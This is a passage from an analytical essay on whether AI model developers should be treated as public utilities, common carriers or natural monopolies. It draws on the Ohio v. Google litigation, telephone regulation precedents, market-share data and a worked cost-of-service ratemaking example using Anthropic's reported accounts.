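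From this she argued that leaving was not a realistic choice. People angry with the water company do not give up water, and she thought most people would not give up Facebook either, however much they came to hate it. If customers cannot discipline a company by leaving, governments will eventually step in. In a passage quoted by Future of Capitalism (2010), she wrote, "Utilities get regulated," adding that this happened less in the United States than anywhere else. She doubted that anything except regulation would stop the company, according to Experientia's *Danah Boyd and the Facebook privacy discussion*.

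The next day, Technology Liberation Front's *Facebook Isn't a "Utility"* (2010) objected that economists use "utility" in a fairly settled sense, usually for an essential facility, and that Facebook lacked the necessary qualities. Benton Institute's *Calling Facebook a Utility Would Only Make Things Worse* summarizes a different objection, that Facebook was an app, even if a dominant one, and that confusing it with a utility would help the real utilities, the broadband companies, avoid oversight.

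boyd had identified a real form of dependence. People could not simply move to a rival because their friends would not all move with them, which is one of the conditions that Sitaraman looks for in a utility. But she was only partly right about what would follow. No American regulator gave Facebook a utility's duties. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, fined it $5 billion over privacy in 2019 and later lost an antitrust case against its parent company, Meta. Both cases relied on general laws that apply to companies whether or not anyone calls them utilities. The European Union went further with a 2022 law for the largest digital platforms, which requires Meta to let rival messaging services connect with its own. That fits boyd's remark about the United States, though European legislators acted because of the platforms' size and their position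 between businesses and customers, not because of Facebook's slogan.

### Ohio's case against Google

Ohio tried a more direct route on June 8, 2021, when its attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a court to declare Google's search engine a common carrier or public utility. He wanted Google to treat competitors' products the same as its own on search results pages, including in advertisements and direct answers, but he did not ask for money. The Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Files Landmark Lawsuit to Declare Google a Public Utility* (2021) gives the example of someone who searches for a flight and sees Google Flights but not offers from Orbitz or Travelocity.

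The public utility claim failed first. According to JURIST's *Ohio AG seeks to have Google declared public utility* (2021), the state relied on a test of whether a business is a matter of public concern and is available to the general public without discrimination. The trial judge dismissed the claim in May 2022. Goldman, a law professor who thinks the lawsuit was absurd, quotes the opinion at length in *Is Google's Search Engine a "Common Carrier"?*. Ohio law excludes information services from regulation by the state's utility commission, and the state could not point to another law that regulated Google as a utility.

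The judge also thought search was different from water or electricity, because the public had no legal right to demand it and Google could close it without notice. Even though the state put Google's market share at 90 percent, the judge expected Bing and other search engines to fill the gap if Google Search closed. He added that Google Search had barely existed two decades earlier. That is a weak reason by itself, since Chicago's grain elevators were also a new industry when Illinois capped their charges. However, Ohio had not passed a statute like the one Illinois used to cap those charges.

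The judge let the common carrier claim continue so that the state could gather evidence. He thought Google's stated mission to make the world's information "universally accessible" might count as holding itself out to the public. Google's users also arguably gave it their data in exchange for its service, though they paid no fee. In *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022), the Ohio Attorney General's office welcomed the decision as the first of its kind.

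Three years later the same judge ruled for Google without a trial. Under Ohio's traditional test, a common carrier must transport people or property for others and must offer to serve everyone without distinction. The judge found that Google met neither requirement, according to the excerpts in Goldman's *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)*. Internet providers carry the information to and from the user, while Google creates a new results page for each search. Google also openly chooses which websites to include and how to rank them.

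Ohio appealed, supported by the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. Open Markets Institute's *Amicus Brief Urges Ohio Court of Appeals to Uphold State’s Authority* (2025) argued that courts as well as legislatures have long been able to require fair treatment from companies that dedicate their services to public use. Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reports that at the April 2026 hearing the presiding judge, Andrew King, wondered whether a ruling for Ohio could open the companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, since their products also select what users see.

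King and two colleagues ruled for Google on June 8, 2026, exactly five years after the state sued. *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the ruling at length. The judges agreed that Google creates its results and does not carry them, writing that common carriers "do not create the cargo they transport." They also saw a problem in the fact that Google's users pay nothing. Courts traditionally checked whether a carrier's rates were reasonable, but without a price, any duty of equal treatment would have to govern the content and order of the results. The judges thought this would interfere with Google's freedom of speech and might also conflict with federal communications policy.

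Ohio had argued that Google's importance brought it within *Munn*. The judges replied that *Munn* allows legislatures to regulate important businesses but does not require courts to do so, and they left any broader response to legislators. They warned that even if legislators acted, common carrier status would trigger free speech review.

The ruling appears to have ended the case. Yost has left office, and Goldman (2026) guesses in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)* that his successors will not want to spend more on it. The highlights from late August to November 20 in the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026) mention no Google case, although a request for review could be pending without appearing there.

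Much of the reasoning would apply to a chatbot, which is even less like a carrier than a search engine because it composes its answers instead of mainly listing other people's pages. The point about price would not apply to the metered service that Altman described. A court or regulator could check whether two similar business customers pay the same rate per token without reading the model's output. That would not be enough to make OpenAI a common carrier under Ohio's test, which also requires a company to transport something. But it would make a law about equal prices easier to write and defend than a law about search rankings.

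### Comparing AI with the telephone network

These cases don't settle whether an AI model is more like the computing services that the FCC left alone or the telephone lines that it regulated. Legislators have quickly extended telecommunications duties to new technologies that closely resembled older ones. Ramzanali (2026), who works on AI policy at Vanderbilt University, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that New York required telegraph companies in 1848 to treat customers alike, four years after Samuel Morse's first demonstration line. Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone." Ramzanali wants Congress to consider a neutrality rule for AI model providers too, though he accepts that telecommunications is far from a perfect comparison.

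Lawrence sees a similar structure in the telephone and AI industries. Telephone networks and foundation models both cost a great deal to build but relatively little to use. Other companies sell products that depend on them, and the market for those products is much easier to enter than the market for networks or models. He worries that model developers could use their position to control applications, as AT&T once used its network to control telephone equipment. Restrictive licenses or app stores might have the same effect as a ban on attachments.

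The AT&T example also gives some evidence about the effects of separation. AT&T owned both the local telephone companies and an equipment maker, Western Electric. The local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, when AT&T agreed to give them up, and 58 percent four years later. Lawrence cites research that found more innovation across the industry after the break-up and no fall in high-quality patents from AT&T's research laboratories, which many people had feared would suffer.

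The comparison is weaker in other respects. Lawrence points out that telephone networks transmit what other people say, while a model produces content. Under the 1980 definitions, an AI answer would be an enhanced service because it gives the customer additional or different information. He also notes that OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, whereas telephone networks have a major upgrade once or twice a decade. Even though telephone technology changed more slowly, the FCC had to replace its 1971 test after nine years, so a detailed rule about AI products could soon be outdated.

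AT&T was also already a regulated monopoly when the FCC protected computing companies from it. Before the break-up it controlled more than 85 percent of local telephone service, and its customers usually had no other line into the building. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) accepts that AI has no equivalent physical connection and describes AI's bottlenecks as economic. A company that controls one layer of the AI stack can still exclude rivals, but a regulator would have to demonstrate that control, which the FCC hardly needed to do for AT&T's wires.

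Whether a model is like the telephone line also depends on who is using it. The model is the computing service for someone who asks ChatGPT a question, but it is closer to the line for a startup that built its product on OpenAI's model, because the startup can't operate without it and may compete with OpenAI's own applications. The telephone precedent therefore supports rules about how model companies supply other businesses much better than rules about what a chatbot tells the public. It supports the rules about supply only if those businesses would find it hard to switch to another model.

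Even good rules of this kind may not last. According to the Brookings essay, the FCC took more than 100 actions to open markets to competition after the 1996 Act, yet mergers rebuilt much of the old AT&T and left a couple of national companies in control of most cable service. The essay also says that Google and Facebook first reached their users over open networks, then built closed systems that made it harder for new companies to reach users that way.

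## Is AI a natural monopoly?

AT&T's customers rarely had another telephone company to choose from, because a rival would have had to wire the same streets again. Economists call this a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more could. Since *Nebbia*, a state has not had to show that an industry is a monopoly before controlling its prices, but natural monopoly is still the best-known economic reason to control them. If a second supplier would mostly add to the total cost, the public may be better off accepting one supplier and limiting its prices.

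Several legal scholars and economists have argued that AI models have economics similar to those of natural monopolies. Their case looked strong in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors. It looks weaker now that several companies sell comparable models and others are some months behind. Chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than models, but concentration alone does not make them natural monopolies.

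### The cost of a second supplier

Let C(q) be the cost of producing a quantity q. A market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms might divide the output that customers want,

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂).

The left side is what one firm would spend to produce everything, and the right side is what two firms would spend to produce the same amount between them. Because the test compares costs, counting the firms in a market does not show whether it is a natural monopoly. Several firms can compete for years in a natural monopoly while losing money, and a firm can be the only seller for another reason, such as a patent.

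AI seems to fit the definition of a natural monopoly because training a model is expensive but answering a question with it is cheap. Suppose, using invented figures, that training a model costs $2 billion and serving each unit of a million tokens costs $1. If customers want 4 billion units, one firm spends $2 billion on training and $4 billion on serving, or $1.50 a unit. Two firms must each train a model, so together they spend $4 billion on training and $4 billion on serving, or $2.00 a unit. If demand grows to 40 billion units, the average cost is $1.05 a unit with one firm and $1.10 with two.

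Growing use therefore shrinks the benefit of having one supplier. The second firm adds $2 billion in both cases, which is a quarter of the two firms' total cost at the lower level of use but less than 5 percent at the higher level. Customers might be willing to pay 5 percent more for a choice of models. But the benefit shrinks only if training costs grow more slowly than use. If each firm had to spend $20 billion on training by the time demand reached 40 billion units, the average cost per unit would again be $1.50 with one firm and $2.00 with two.

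The formal condition for a natural monopoly holds in all of these cases. As long as training costs something and the cost of serving each unit stays the same, one firm is cheaper than two by exactly one training run, however large the market gets. Much ordinary software would meet that condition too, so it is more useful to compare the saving with the total cost.

The example also assumes that serving costs do not rise as a firm grows. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. The same is true of data centers, but a company can copy a trained model to as many data centers as it likes, so a single AI supplier would mainly save on training and research.

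### The case for natural monopoly

The argument that AI is a natural monopoly predates ChatGPT's success. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) drew on computer science, economics and law to conclude that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies. This was most likely where development and computing costs were especially high and network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, were especially strong.

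Narechania thought the market could favor a single firm because the average computing cost per query would keep falling as use grew, and because the first firm in a market would get data from real customers before its rivals did. But Narechania also conceded that most software is cheap to develop compared with a power plant and an electric grid, and that different products could coexist, such as one music service that recommends songs by genre and another that recommends them by lyrics.

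In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) examined what developers spend money on and which inputs are scarce. They found large economies of scale, because developers can spread the cost of training over many customers, and economies of scope, because one model can plan a holiday or check computer code with only minor changes. They also found that shortages of data, computing power and skilled engineers made entry harder, but considered network effects relatively minor.

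They expected the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly and saw intense competition among the less capable ones. In principle, they wrote, a single producer at the frontier would be most efficient, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs. But that producer would have great market power, so they thought regulators might need to treat leading developers much like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access.

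Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) extended the concern to the whole AI stack. They argued that the cost of training keeps competitors out at the model layer. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that Narechania and Sitaraman expected concentration to bring high prices, poor service and discrimination between customers.

Later that year, the research organization RAND published a more systematic assessment, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024). It described how companies produce foundation models and assessed the market at the time against general criteria for a natural monopoly: how alike the products are, economies of scale and scope, network effects, and sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the assessment among works that find features of natural monopoly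 in this market.

The RAND researchers' analysis is partly out of date. It treated the computing needed to run a model as a less significant cost than training it. By 2026, Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's cost of serving its users at perhaps $5 billion and cited speculation that GPT-5 had cost about $1 billion to train. If those figures are roughly right, a second company that trained an equally good model would add about a sixth to the total cost of training and serving.

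### What changed after 2023

Korinek and Vipra changed their assessment within 14 months. In their 2023 paper, GPT-4 had a significant lead over every other model. By the time of their 2024 revision, *Concentrating Intelligence*, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. OpenAI's best model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's best on a given request, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra no longer mentioned natural monopoly in the abstract, and wrote instead that economies of scale might push the market toward greater concentration in the future.

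The revised paper also reported that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer.

Fierce price competition is good for customers, but it can also occur in a natural monopoly. In the example above, two firms in a price war would charge $1 per million tokens, and neither would recover its $2 billion in training costs. If that continued, one would eventually leave or merge with the other, and the survivor could raise its price. Goldstein and Salib note that the leading AI companies operate at a loss, and attribute this mostly to heavy spending on research and growth. They may be right, but a company has to keep spending on research to stay at the frontier, so at least some of that spending is a fixed cost of competing.

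Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, have made the fullest case that AI is not a natural monopoly. They do not think a $1 billion training run is enough to keep competitors out, because the market is so large. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by early 2026, and OpenAI expected revenue of over $13 billion in 2025.

Their other main argument is that a company can follow the leaders cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a firm that waited three years could match the $2 billion model in the example for about $90 million. Adding this firm to a market of 4 billion units would raise the average cost per unit only from $1.50 to about $1.52. They say railroads would have been much less worrying as monopolies if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

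Goldstein and Salib's best-known example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 model outperformed the original GPT-4. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, while GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of working out how to build such a cheap model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that others can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

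But by the time the follower in this argument matches a model, the leader has a newer one. According to a source that Goldstein and Salib cite for rising costs, the computing cost of training the largest models was doubling every eight months. So matching a fixed standard gets cheaper while staying at the frontier gets more expensive. This supports the distinction that Vipra and Korinek drew in 2023, although several companies have been at the frontier since then.

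It is harder to say whether costs at the frontier are rising faster than demand. Costs that double every eight months grow about 2.8-fold a year. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimates that business spending on AI more than quadrupled in a year, to $177 billion, so demand has recently grown faster than costs, though this may not last. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that American businesses' AI spending rose only 1.65 percent in October, according to the payments company Ramp, which tracks their purchases.

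The argument from network effects has weakened more. Goldstein and Salib say that developers now improve models mainly by having them attempt hard problems with checkable answers, so engineers who can design good problems matter more than records of what users typed. Harvard's D3 Institute summarizes research that found weaker feedback from user data in generative AI than in search or social media. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) likewise argues that fears of a data-based monopoly are overstated. But the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* points out that developers are running short of public text, which makes private data more valuable and favors the large technology companies that already hold it.

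### Market shares, prices and switching

The market for AI models does not appear to be settling into a monopoly yet, because the early leader, OpenAI, lost its lead to Anthropic within two years. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated how businesses divided their spending on access to models. In figures that Ramzanali and Rajan reproduce, Anthropic received 40 percent in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent, Google 21 percent and Meta 8 percent. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had held about half of the market and Anthropic a much smaller share.

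A survey by the venture capital firm a16z gives a different order. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* found that OpenAI still received about 56 percent of large companies' spending, though its rivals were gaining. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so in both surveys the top company was one the publisher had invested in. The surveys may also have covered different customers and products.

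The 2026 figures come from narrower samples. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in May among American businesses that pay through Ramp. OpenAI then began to recover, according to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026). In August, the news site VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly use to build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. OpenAI led, according to *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026).

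| What the source measured | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business use in mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Share of spending on model access in 2025 (Ramzanali and Rajan) | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| Share among Ramp's customers in May 2026 (Begeek) | 39% | 41% | not given |
| Main agent platform in August 2026 (Marshall) | 33% | 11% | 24% |

None of these measures shows a single company taking over. But a change of leader does not make a market less concentrated. In Menlo's 2025 figures, three companies received 88 percent of the spending. American competition agencies often measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, and under their 2023 merger guidelines a market is highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. The squares of the four largest shares in Menlo's estimate alone add up to 2,834. This looks like an oligopoly,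 in which a few firms share most of the market. Narechania has come to mention that possibility too. *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*, a set of interview notes, predicts a natural monopoly or a "natural oligopoly."

Businesses seem able to switch between AI developers. A 2024 survey quoted by Willison (2024) found that companies changing models most often cited security and safety, price, and performance as their reasons. Begeek likewise concluded from the Ramp data that business customers still move between developers as models and prices change. Many companies also use more than one developer. In data that a16z cites from a panel of about 1,000 companies, around 85 percent used OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic, so roughly 40 percent or more must have used both.

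Agents could make switching harder, because a company that builds its procedures around one developer's tools has more to rebuild if it leaves. VentureBeat found that 69 percent of the companies that used OpenAI's agent tools made them their main platform, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's. The samples were small, at 75 and 45 companies, and the survey measured which platform companies chose, not whether they could leave it. Still, a regulator would learn more about dependence from this kind of evidence than from market shares alone.

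Prices are also hard to interpret. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model in 2025 and only $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. But GPT-6 Astra costs $10, the same as o3 did. The price of a given level of ability has fallen very quickly, but the price of the best model has not fallen steadily.

Companies also charge very different prices at the same time. On July 17, 2026, list prices per million output tokens ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). This twelvefold gap could mean that the developer of the best model has market power, that the model costs more to run, or that it finishes work in fewer attempts. PitchBook favors the last explanation.

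Competition is strong among cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $6 per million output tokens in July, and GPT-6 Luna now costs $0.50, though the two models may not be the same size. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written digest of a TechCrunch story, says OpenAI and Anthropic roughly halved their prices while customers kept using more tokens. A secure monopolist would have little reason to cut prices while usage was growing.

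### Competition from open-weight models

Open-weight models are the cheapest alternative to the leading models. Other companies can run a published model and compete to sell access to it, which keeps its price close to the cost of computing. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by about six months. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they were still some months behind the leaders at the end of 2026. According to Rev's transcript of the March summit, Altman accepted that China led in open models and in cheap access to models two generations old.

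Businesses have used free models less than that short lag might suggest. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures found that Meta's Llama models accounted for 9 percent of business use and DeepSeek's for 1 percent. Free models may still hold down prices, because a customer who could switch to one can bargain for a better price without switching. But this effect is weakest on the hardest work, because when only the newest model can do a job, older ones don't limit what its developer can charge.

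The supply of open models also depends on companies continuing to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to publish Llama because it earns its money from advertising, and that it had entered the market too late to compete at the frontier. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data on published models to estimate how developers decide how open to be and how other companies choose which model to build on. They found that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must have been counting on later gains. If those gains don't arrive, developers may stop publishing their best models, which would remove one of the stronger arguments against calling AI a natural monopoly.

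### Chips, cloud computing and applications

Even a competitive market for models would depend on suppliers in less competitive markets. Goldstein and Salib, who reject the monopoly argument for models, acknowledge that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. In *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, Narechania finds growing concentration at every layer. The paper recommends a different remedy for each, such as subsidies for new chip factories and a publicly owned cloud service that would give customers another option.

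Chips have the narrowest bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most specialized AI chips and has kept high profit margins. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia and others, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Rivals including AMD and Google have entered the design business, and OpenAI is developing a chip for running models. Altman said in March that he expected OpenAI to deploy it at scale by the end of the year. Entry into manufacturing is much harder, and Altman has said that no other company can match some of what TSMC does.

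Cloud computing is also concentrated. Former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler said three companies control two-thirds of American cloud computing capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). The three largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But these companies probably do not form a natural monopoly in the strict sense. A large provider can buy chips and electricity on better terms, yet each new data center needs its own buildings, chips and power, whoever owns it. Splitting the market between several large providers therefore need not cost much more than leaving it to one.

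The concentration can still do harm. McNish (2026) argues that the traditional definition has made natural monopoly a "unicorn" that economists can describe but never find, and proposes a five-part test to replace it. McNish would use the revised theory to decide when large technology companies need full regulation and when antitrust law, separation or nondiscrimination rules would suit them better. For cloud computing, the case for these narrower remedies is stronger than the case for regulating the industry like a local water company.

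The layers also overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips, rent out computing power, develop models and sell applications. All three have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, even though they compete with these developers. Ramzanali and Rajan therefore doubt that the two developers are independent challengers. Goldstein and Salib leave such links out of their analysis because they think the effects are hard to predict. For example, Google's move into chips gave Nvidia a new competitor. But leaving the links out makes the model market look more independent of the other layers than it is, since a supplier of computing power could favor its own models.

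Altman's forecast suggests that the lower layers will matter more over time. At the summit he compared the discovery behind modern AI to the transistor. The basic ideas would become widely known and "fit on a T-shirt," he said, while companies would still differ in their manufacturing skill, their data and how well their products fit into customers' work. He expected them to differ most in how much infrastructure they have. The forecast suited his audience of investors, but the transistor industry does fit the pattern he described, since how transistors work is widely known and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

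If he is right, secret methods will not protect a monopoly in models, but the need for expensive infrastructure may limit how many companies can build the best ones. A second company would need enough money, chips and electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both obtained these, though partly with money from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

Applications look the most open to competition of the four layers. Menlo Ventures counted at least 10 AI products with annual revenue above $1 billion in 2025 and 50 with more than $100 million, though its count included the leading developers' own model services. About half of the startups in two recent classes at Y Combinator, a program that funds new companies, were building AI applications. Most of these applications run on another company's model, so a market with hundreds of sellers can still depend on three or four suppliers.

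### Can a brief lead do lasting harm?

If the leading model changes every few months, there may never be a permanent monopoly. Ramzanali and Rajan worry that customers could instead face a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another has a monopolist's advantages for the few months after a major release. They think this could be worse for application developers and users than an ordinary monopoly. A developer that loses access to the best model might not survive until a rival catches up, and a company that uses its lead to win customers might keep them after losing the lead.

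Defenders of the current market see the same turnover as proof that competition works. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* says that regulators have investigated the industry for several years without finding durable market power or demonstrable harm to competition. Goldstein and Salib argue that a temporary lead can even be useful. They cite work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt suggesting that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit when they succeed. A few months of high prices would reward the company that built the best model, and followers would then bring the price down. On this view, the government should do nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They reason that experts disagree about how to improve AI, and that the best way to find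 out is to let several companies try.

The record so far supports the defenders' view that leads don't last. OpenAI had the best-known product and the best model in 2023, but lost half its share of business use in less than two years. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a 2023 paper by Vipra and Korinek for the claim that small leads grow into lasting control. But Vipra and Korinek were more guarded, writing that early leaders would keep their advantage only through special effort, including heavy spending on products, marketing and distribution.

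The future could be different if a lead in AI helped a company improve its next model faster, a possibility both pairs of researchers raise. This is less speculative than it was in 2023, because AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research. A company with the best internal model could use it to extend its lead before anyone else could buy access to an equivalent. Competitors might then fall further behind each year, even if they could still copy last year's models cheaply. Market shares would be slow to show this, because they measure sales and not the models companies use internally.

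Ramzanali and Rajan are also right that a market can recover from conduct that ruins some of the businesses in it. A developer's six-month lead hardly matters to someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals, but it could ruin a startup that needs the leading model and competes with the company that supplies it. The startup's failure would barely change average prices or market shares. A rule on how developers treat such customers could apply to whichever company was ahead, whereas a price cap designed for one permanent monopolist might apply to the wrong company by the time it took effect.

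## Could a regulator set the price of AI?

Competition between AI developers would not by itself stop a legislature from controlling their prices, since New York controlled the price of milk when many farmers and shops were selling it. But a regulator would need a way to work out the right price. American commissions have traditionally started from a company's costs. That method suits AI developers much less well than water companies, whose product and equipment change slowly.

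### From costs to prices

Under cost-of-service regulation, a commission first calculates the revenue requirement, which is the total that a company may collect from its customers in a year:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include wages, fuel and repairs. Depreciation spreads the price of long-lived equipment over the years the company uses it. The rate base is the invested capital on which the company may earn a return, usually the original cost of its equipment minus the depreciation so far. The allowed return has to cover interest for lenders and a profit for shareholders.

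Suppose a water company has operating costs of $50 million, depreciation of $10 million and taxes of $5 million. Its rate base is $250 million and the commission allows a return of 8 percent, which adds $20 million. The revenue requirement is therefore $85 million. If the company expects to sell 17 billion gallons, the average price is $5 per thousand gallons.

The commission then divides the $85 million among groups of customers, usually according to what it costs to serve them. A factory that uses water steadily may cost less per gallon to serve than households that all water their lawns on the same summer evenings, because the pipes and pumps have to be big enough for the busiest hours. Each group pays its share through charges such as a monthly fee plus a price per gallon. Commissions settle these matters in a rate case, a proceeding that often takes most of a year and lets customers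 dispute the company's figures.

The Constitution limits how low the resulting prices can be. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), a federal agency had ordered a gas company to cut its annual charges by about $3.6 million. The agency allowed a 6.5 percent return on what the company had invested, minus depreciation. The company wanted 8 percent on a much higher valuation, based partly on the cost of replacing its property.

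The Supreme Court upheld the cut by five votes to three. Justice Douglas wrote that "it is not theory but the impact of the rate order which counts." Regulators may use any formula, as long as the overall result lets the company stay in business, keep its credit and attract capital. Investors should also be able to earn about what they would from other businesses with similar risks.

*Hope* also freed regulators from having to base prices on the market value of a company's property. Douglas pointed out that the old method was circular, because the value depends on the prices the company can charge. The problem would be extreme for an AI company. Some investors were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. A 10 percent return on that sum would be $150 billion a year, more than twice the company's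 current annualized revenue.

A regulator would find it hard to avoid comparing an AI developer's returns with those of businesses that carry similar risks. Investors in an AI developer could lose everything, so they would expect a much higher return than lenders to a water company, who expect it to exist in 30 years. But in 1945 the Supreme Court held, in a case about San Francisco's streetcars, that regulators do not have to make up for value a company has lost to economic forces. An AI developer that lost its customers to a better model therefore could not demand higher rates to restore its profits.

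### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the fall of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the formula can be tried on a real AI company. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion, operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. A regulator would ignore this charge because it is not a cost of serving customers.

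The accounts do not include a regulator's rate base, so this example uses an invented rate base of $20 billion and an invented allowed return of 10 percent a year. The return would be $2 billion a year, or $0.5 billion for the quarter. Operating expenses already include depreciation, and the example assumes no income tax, so adding the return to operating expenses gives the revenue requirement. It is $18.0 billion, about 6 percent more than Anthropic collected. A regulator that accepted all of these costs would therefore allow Anthropic to raise its prices.

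But regulators can reject costs, and commissions often refuse to make customers pay for a utility's charitable giving. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its expenses included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without those charges, the revenue requirement falls below Anthropic's actual revenue, so prices would fall instead of rise.

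A bigger question is whether today's customers should pay to develop models they cannot use yet. A regulator might decide that they should not. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, according to 吕's report, and the research firm Sacra points out that this includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests. The last row of the table assumes that $4 billion of that total went to future models, which is another invented figure.

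| Costs the regulator accepts | Revenue requirement | Compared with actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All operating expenses, plus the return | $18.0 billion | 6% higher |
| The same, without the donation program | $16.0 billion | 5.5% lower |
| The same, also without $4 billion for future models | $12.0 billion | 29% lower |

Electricity regulators have long made similar exclusions. Many states let a utility earn a return on a power plant only once the plant is "used and useful." In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that stopped utilities from charging customers for nuclear plants they had planned and then canceled.

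But an AI developer that could never recover its research spending would have little reason to train another model. The regulator could instead add a model's cost to the rate base at release and write it off over the model's working life, which might be only months. It would also have to decide whether customers or shareholders should pay for training runs that failed.

The result also depends heavily on timing. With the same invented rate base and return, and all expenses accepted, the formula would have justified prices 46 percent higher than Anthropic's in the first quarter of 2026, 4 percent lower in the second and 6 percent higher in the third. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains why. Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its costs are fixed in the short term, like those of an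 airline that has leased its aircraft. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144 percent and computing costs 64 percent. In the third, revenue rose 47 percent and computing costs 77 percent.

Commissions smooth out such swings by using the costs of a whole "test year." For a company that more than doubled its revenue in three months, a test year would be out of date before the rate case ended.

Permission to raise prices might not help Anthropic much anyway. A water company that charges 6 percent more keeps nearly all its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing commitments remain. If a developer with $10 billion in fixed costs sold 10 billion units, each unit would have to cover $1 of those costs. If it lost a fifth of those sales to rivals, each remaining unit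 would have to cover $1.25, and the higher price could drive away more customers. In a competitive market, a regulated rate can cap the price, but it can't guarantee that the company collects its revenue requirement.

### Chips, leases and overbuilding

Cost-of-service regulation can also encourage a company to own too much equipment, a problem the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962. If the allowed return is higher than what the company pays its investors, every extra dollar in the rate base adds to profit, while the company recovers only the amount it spends on wages or rent.

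Suppose a developer could rent the computing power it needs for $300 million a year, or buy $1 billion of chips that would cost $200 million a year in depreciation and $30 million to run. Its investors want a return of 8 percent, or $80 million in the first year. Owning the chips would then cost $310 million that year, so renting is cheaper. But if the regulator allows a return of 10 percent, the developer can charge customers $330 million for chips it owns and keep the extra $20 million. It makes no profit on rented chips.

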